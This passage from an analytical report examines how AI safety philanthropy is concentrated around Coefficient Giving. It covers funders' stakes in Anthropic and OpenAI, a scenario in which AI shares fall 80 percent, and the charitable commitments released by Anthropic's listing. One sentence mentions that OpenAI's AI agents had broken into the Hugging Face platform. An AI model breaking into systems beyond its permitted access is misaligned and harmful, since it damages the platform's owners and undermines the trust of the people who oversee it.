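Large advisers have advantages. Coefficient Giving has made AI safety grants since 2015 and often receives private information about how they turned out. It also knows which grants are about to be approved. Muehlhauser suggested that some organizations that looked short of money to outsiders had just received a large grant that wasn't yet public. An outside donor might then fund work that was already paid for.

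If a project needs $1 million, two funders who don't coordinate might give it $2 million in total, or nothing because each expects the other to pay. One adviser with a complete list of the project's donors can arrange exactly $1 million.

Mowshowitz expected many new donors to make such mistakes because they would be busy, have expertise in other fields, and face applicants with strong reasons to exaggerate. He thought they would waste money by failing to coordinate, but also that they would rely too much on large, cautious grantmaking organizations that "make correlated mistakes" and overlook small or strange projects. He preferred a shared platform where donors could choose different evaluators, read their disagreements and split the cost of grants.

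Lightcone Commons is meant to provide this coordination without a central decision-maker. Donors and evaluators can see the applications and most of the evaluations, and other funds can import their own proposals. Evaluators get 2 percent of the money donors direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 percent. The evaluator fee pays evaluators for their work, but it also gives them a reason to attract more money than they can use well.

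One person replying to Muehlhauser proposed a simpler improvement, that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had not fully funded particular applicants. The fund could then distinguish a weak project from a good one that needed other donors. This would preserve much of the benefit of a single adviser while leaving the decision to two groups.

One adviser's experience can also encourage too much trust. Open Philanthropy made an early grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. A critic in the same discussion thought the grant looked like a serious mistake in hindsight, and wanted Coefficient Giving to publicly examine what had gone wrong before hiring more of the field's talent.

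### Which funders hold shares in AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest exposure to an AI company. It holds 26 percent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values that stake at about $130 billion. Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, equal to 5 percent of the company, to its own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so a nonprofit that criticizes Anthropic and applies to the fund would be asking part of the company for money.

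Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Longterm Wiki's page *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the stake at $500 million. That figure comes from a secondary database, and the shares may have become much more valuable since the transfer.

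Four of the main philanthropic funders of AI safety have had a financial connection to one AI company, Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, as Macroscopic was then called, also took part. Some of them may have sold their shares since.

Because Moskovitz and Tuna moved the Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, they cannot spend the gains on themselves. But the nonprofit still benefits from Anthropic's success, because a higher share price gives it more money for its causes. Outsiders also cannot tell who controls the nonprofit or what it plans to fund.

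Coefficient Giving has a stricter policy for shares it receives when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. It will normally donate them immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would then keep a financial interest in the companies. This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy credibly independent, but the policy covers only new investments, not the couple's earlier Anthropic stake.

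In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". (An IPO is a company's first public sale of shares.) Stan's example was Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to study how its AI agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million.

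The argument applies better to future donors than to Redwood's current funding. Good Ventures' money comes mostly from older technology companies. In November 2025 Fortune traced Moskovitz's own $10 billion fortune to Facebook and Asana. According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, the foundation alone had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024. A $500 million Anthropic stake would be about 6 percent of that, so Good Ventures could lose the whole stake and still fund Redwood.

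### What an 80 percent fall would do

If AI companies' shares fell 80 percent, Moskovitz's reported stake would drop from $500 million to $100 million. The $400 million loss would be close to the total Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, but only about 5 percent of Good Ventures' 2024 assets.

The other funders would probably lose more. The table below starts from Manifund's forecasts for 2026 and assumes that Coefficient Giving's grants stay the same, the OpenAI Foundation's grants fall by 80 percent, and half of the remaining money comes from AI shares, with that half also falling by 80 percent. The last assumption is only an illustration, because most funders do not publish their donors' investments.

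| | Forecast | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | $50 million |
| All other funders | $602 million | $361 million |
| Total | $1,852 million | $1,411 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 54% | 71% |

The field would lose about a quarter of its money, and Coefficient Giving's share would return almost to its 2025 level. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also invests heavily in AI, so Good Ventures might lose money too. If Coefficient Giving's grants fell by 30 percent as well, the field would shrink to $1.1 billion and Coefficient Giving's share would be 63 percent.

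The OpenAI Foundation could avoid such a cut, provided it could sell some shares. Its expected $250 million in grants is about 0.2 percent of its $130 billion stake. If the stake fell 80 percent, to $26 billion, the same grants would still be only about 1 percent of it.

Individual employees have less protection from a fall in the share price. An employee who has $10 million in Anthropic shares and $1 million in other savings, and wants to keep $3 million, can give away $8 million. If the share price falls 80 percent, the shares are worth $2 million and the employee has only $3 million in total, which leaves nothing to give.

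The reason for the fall would also affect how much money the field needed. It might need less if AI progress had stalled. If a serious accident had frightened investors, it might need more just as many of its donors became poorer.

### The $40 billion projection

Berger told Smith in September 2026 that AI wealth could add "something in the ballpark" of $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He drew on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger's figure assumed that both listings happened and that donors spent 10 percent of the assets each year. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, though it was less than a tenth of total American giving.

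The projection covers giving to all causes. If 1 percent of the money went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year. At 5 percent it would gain $2 billion, more than all the philanthropic AI safety funding that Manifund expected for 2026. A change of a few percentage points in the share donors give to AI safety would matter more to the field than any existing funder except Coefficient Giving.

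Berger did not know how much of the money from Anthropic's donors would pass through Coefficient Giving, since those donors are many separate individuals. According to Pollard, he had said in July that the organization might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

### What Anthropic's listing has released

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offering price of $83. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that TechCrunch estimated that day that the company's and employees' charitable commitments were worth $156 billion. Four days later, the shares behind those commitments were worth about $144 billion. The $12 billion difference was more than six times the AI safety field's expected income for the year, though no charity had lost money it could spend.

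| Commitment | Estimated value | Position on 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; recipients undecided |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 a share | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
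| Company match for employees | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Fund for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million through 2027 | First $500,000 paid |

Canelakes identified only one payment to charities from these commitments, the $500,000. It went to a food bank, two groups that help poor and homeless people, and a toy program. None of it went to AI safety, and it did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

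Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, noted that they could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds as well as directly to charities. A founder could therefore keep the promise years before a research group received anything. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares, although they could possibly sell some after about six months.

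Employees' money is likely to move sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program, and the company gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer staff pledge. Much of this money will probably go into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had already told prospective investors about a non-cash expense connected with its giving. A company can record that kind of expense long before a charity receives any cash.

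The Public Benefit Fund may never give much to AI safety nonprofits. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company does its AI safety research internally, and the fund would let it try other things, such as helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund's shares cannot pay for lobbying. Anthropic separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this was political spending and did not result from the listing.

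### What made the funding less concentrated

AI wealth is the largest identifiable cause of the expected fall in concentration in 2026. In Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving were expected to increase their giving by about $695 million. The OpenAI Foundation accounted for $250 million of this, or 36 percent. Its money comes from its stake in OpenAI and would have existed even if Good Ventures had not left any funding area.

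Most of the rest is harder to trace to particular donors. Longview expected to give $140 million more than in 2025, Astralis up to $100 million more and Macroscopic $70 million more. Some of their donors may be AI company employees or investors, but the funders have not published enough to show how many. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $29 million more, the same amount that Moskovitz contributed, so its increase did little to reduce the field's dependence on him.

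The timing also favors AI wealth as an explanation. Good Ventures announced the exits in June 2024, yet its share of the field's money probably rose in 2025. If the exits alone had attracted replacement donors, the share should have fallen earlier. This evidence is only suggestive, because new funders need time to hire staff and choose grants. But cuts worth at most $40 million a year across all causes could not have produced the new fortunes. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua.

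The multi-donor model probably comes second, although its effect is mostly missing from Manifund's figures. If Coefficient Giving persuades outside donors to give an additional $300 million to AI safety in a year, Good Ventures' share of the money in the 2026 forecasts would fall from 54 to 46 percent. That drop is about as large as the OpenAI Foundation's effect. But the share that Coefficient Giving advises on would rise to 60 percent.

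The lead exposure fund is good evidence that the model can attract money without an AI boom, since AI fortunes had no obvious part in it. AI safety benefited much less, because outside donors gave mostly to global health before the renaming. Some donors who wanted advice on AI risks would probably have found Longview or another adviser if Open Philanthropy had turned them away.

The exits themselves had a small dollar effect on AI safety funding. Lightcone Commons is perhaps the best candidate for a new funder that grew out of the dispute, because Habryka had argued for years that the field needed alternatives to Open Philanthropy. But he had built Lightspeed Grants before the exits, and without Lightcone Commons' $45 million, Coefficient Giving's forecast share would be 55 percent instead of 54. The link between the exits and new funding is much clearer in animal welfare, where the Navigation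 Fund explicitly took over grants that Good Ventures was ending.

The exits may have changed grantees' behavior more than they changed total funding. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They had also learned this from FTX's collapse, so the exits were not the only cause. Shorb expected mid-sized donors to matter a great deal and had already met a couple of Anthropic employees.

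Some new money has little to do with either AI fortunes or Coefficient Giving. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, have pledged $500 million over five years to a coalition called Humanity AI, which had announced $18 million in grants by May 2026 (Cummings, 2026, *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*). The foundations have their own endowments and staff, which makes them more independent of Good Ventures than most of the funders in Manifund's table. But they are mainly interested in AI's effects on the public, so a laboratory that studies how to control advanced AI systems may not fit their priorities.
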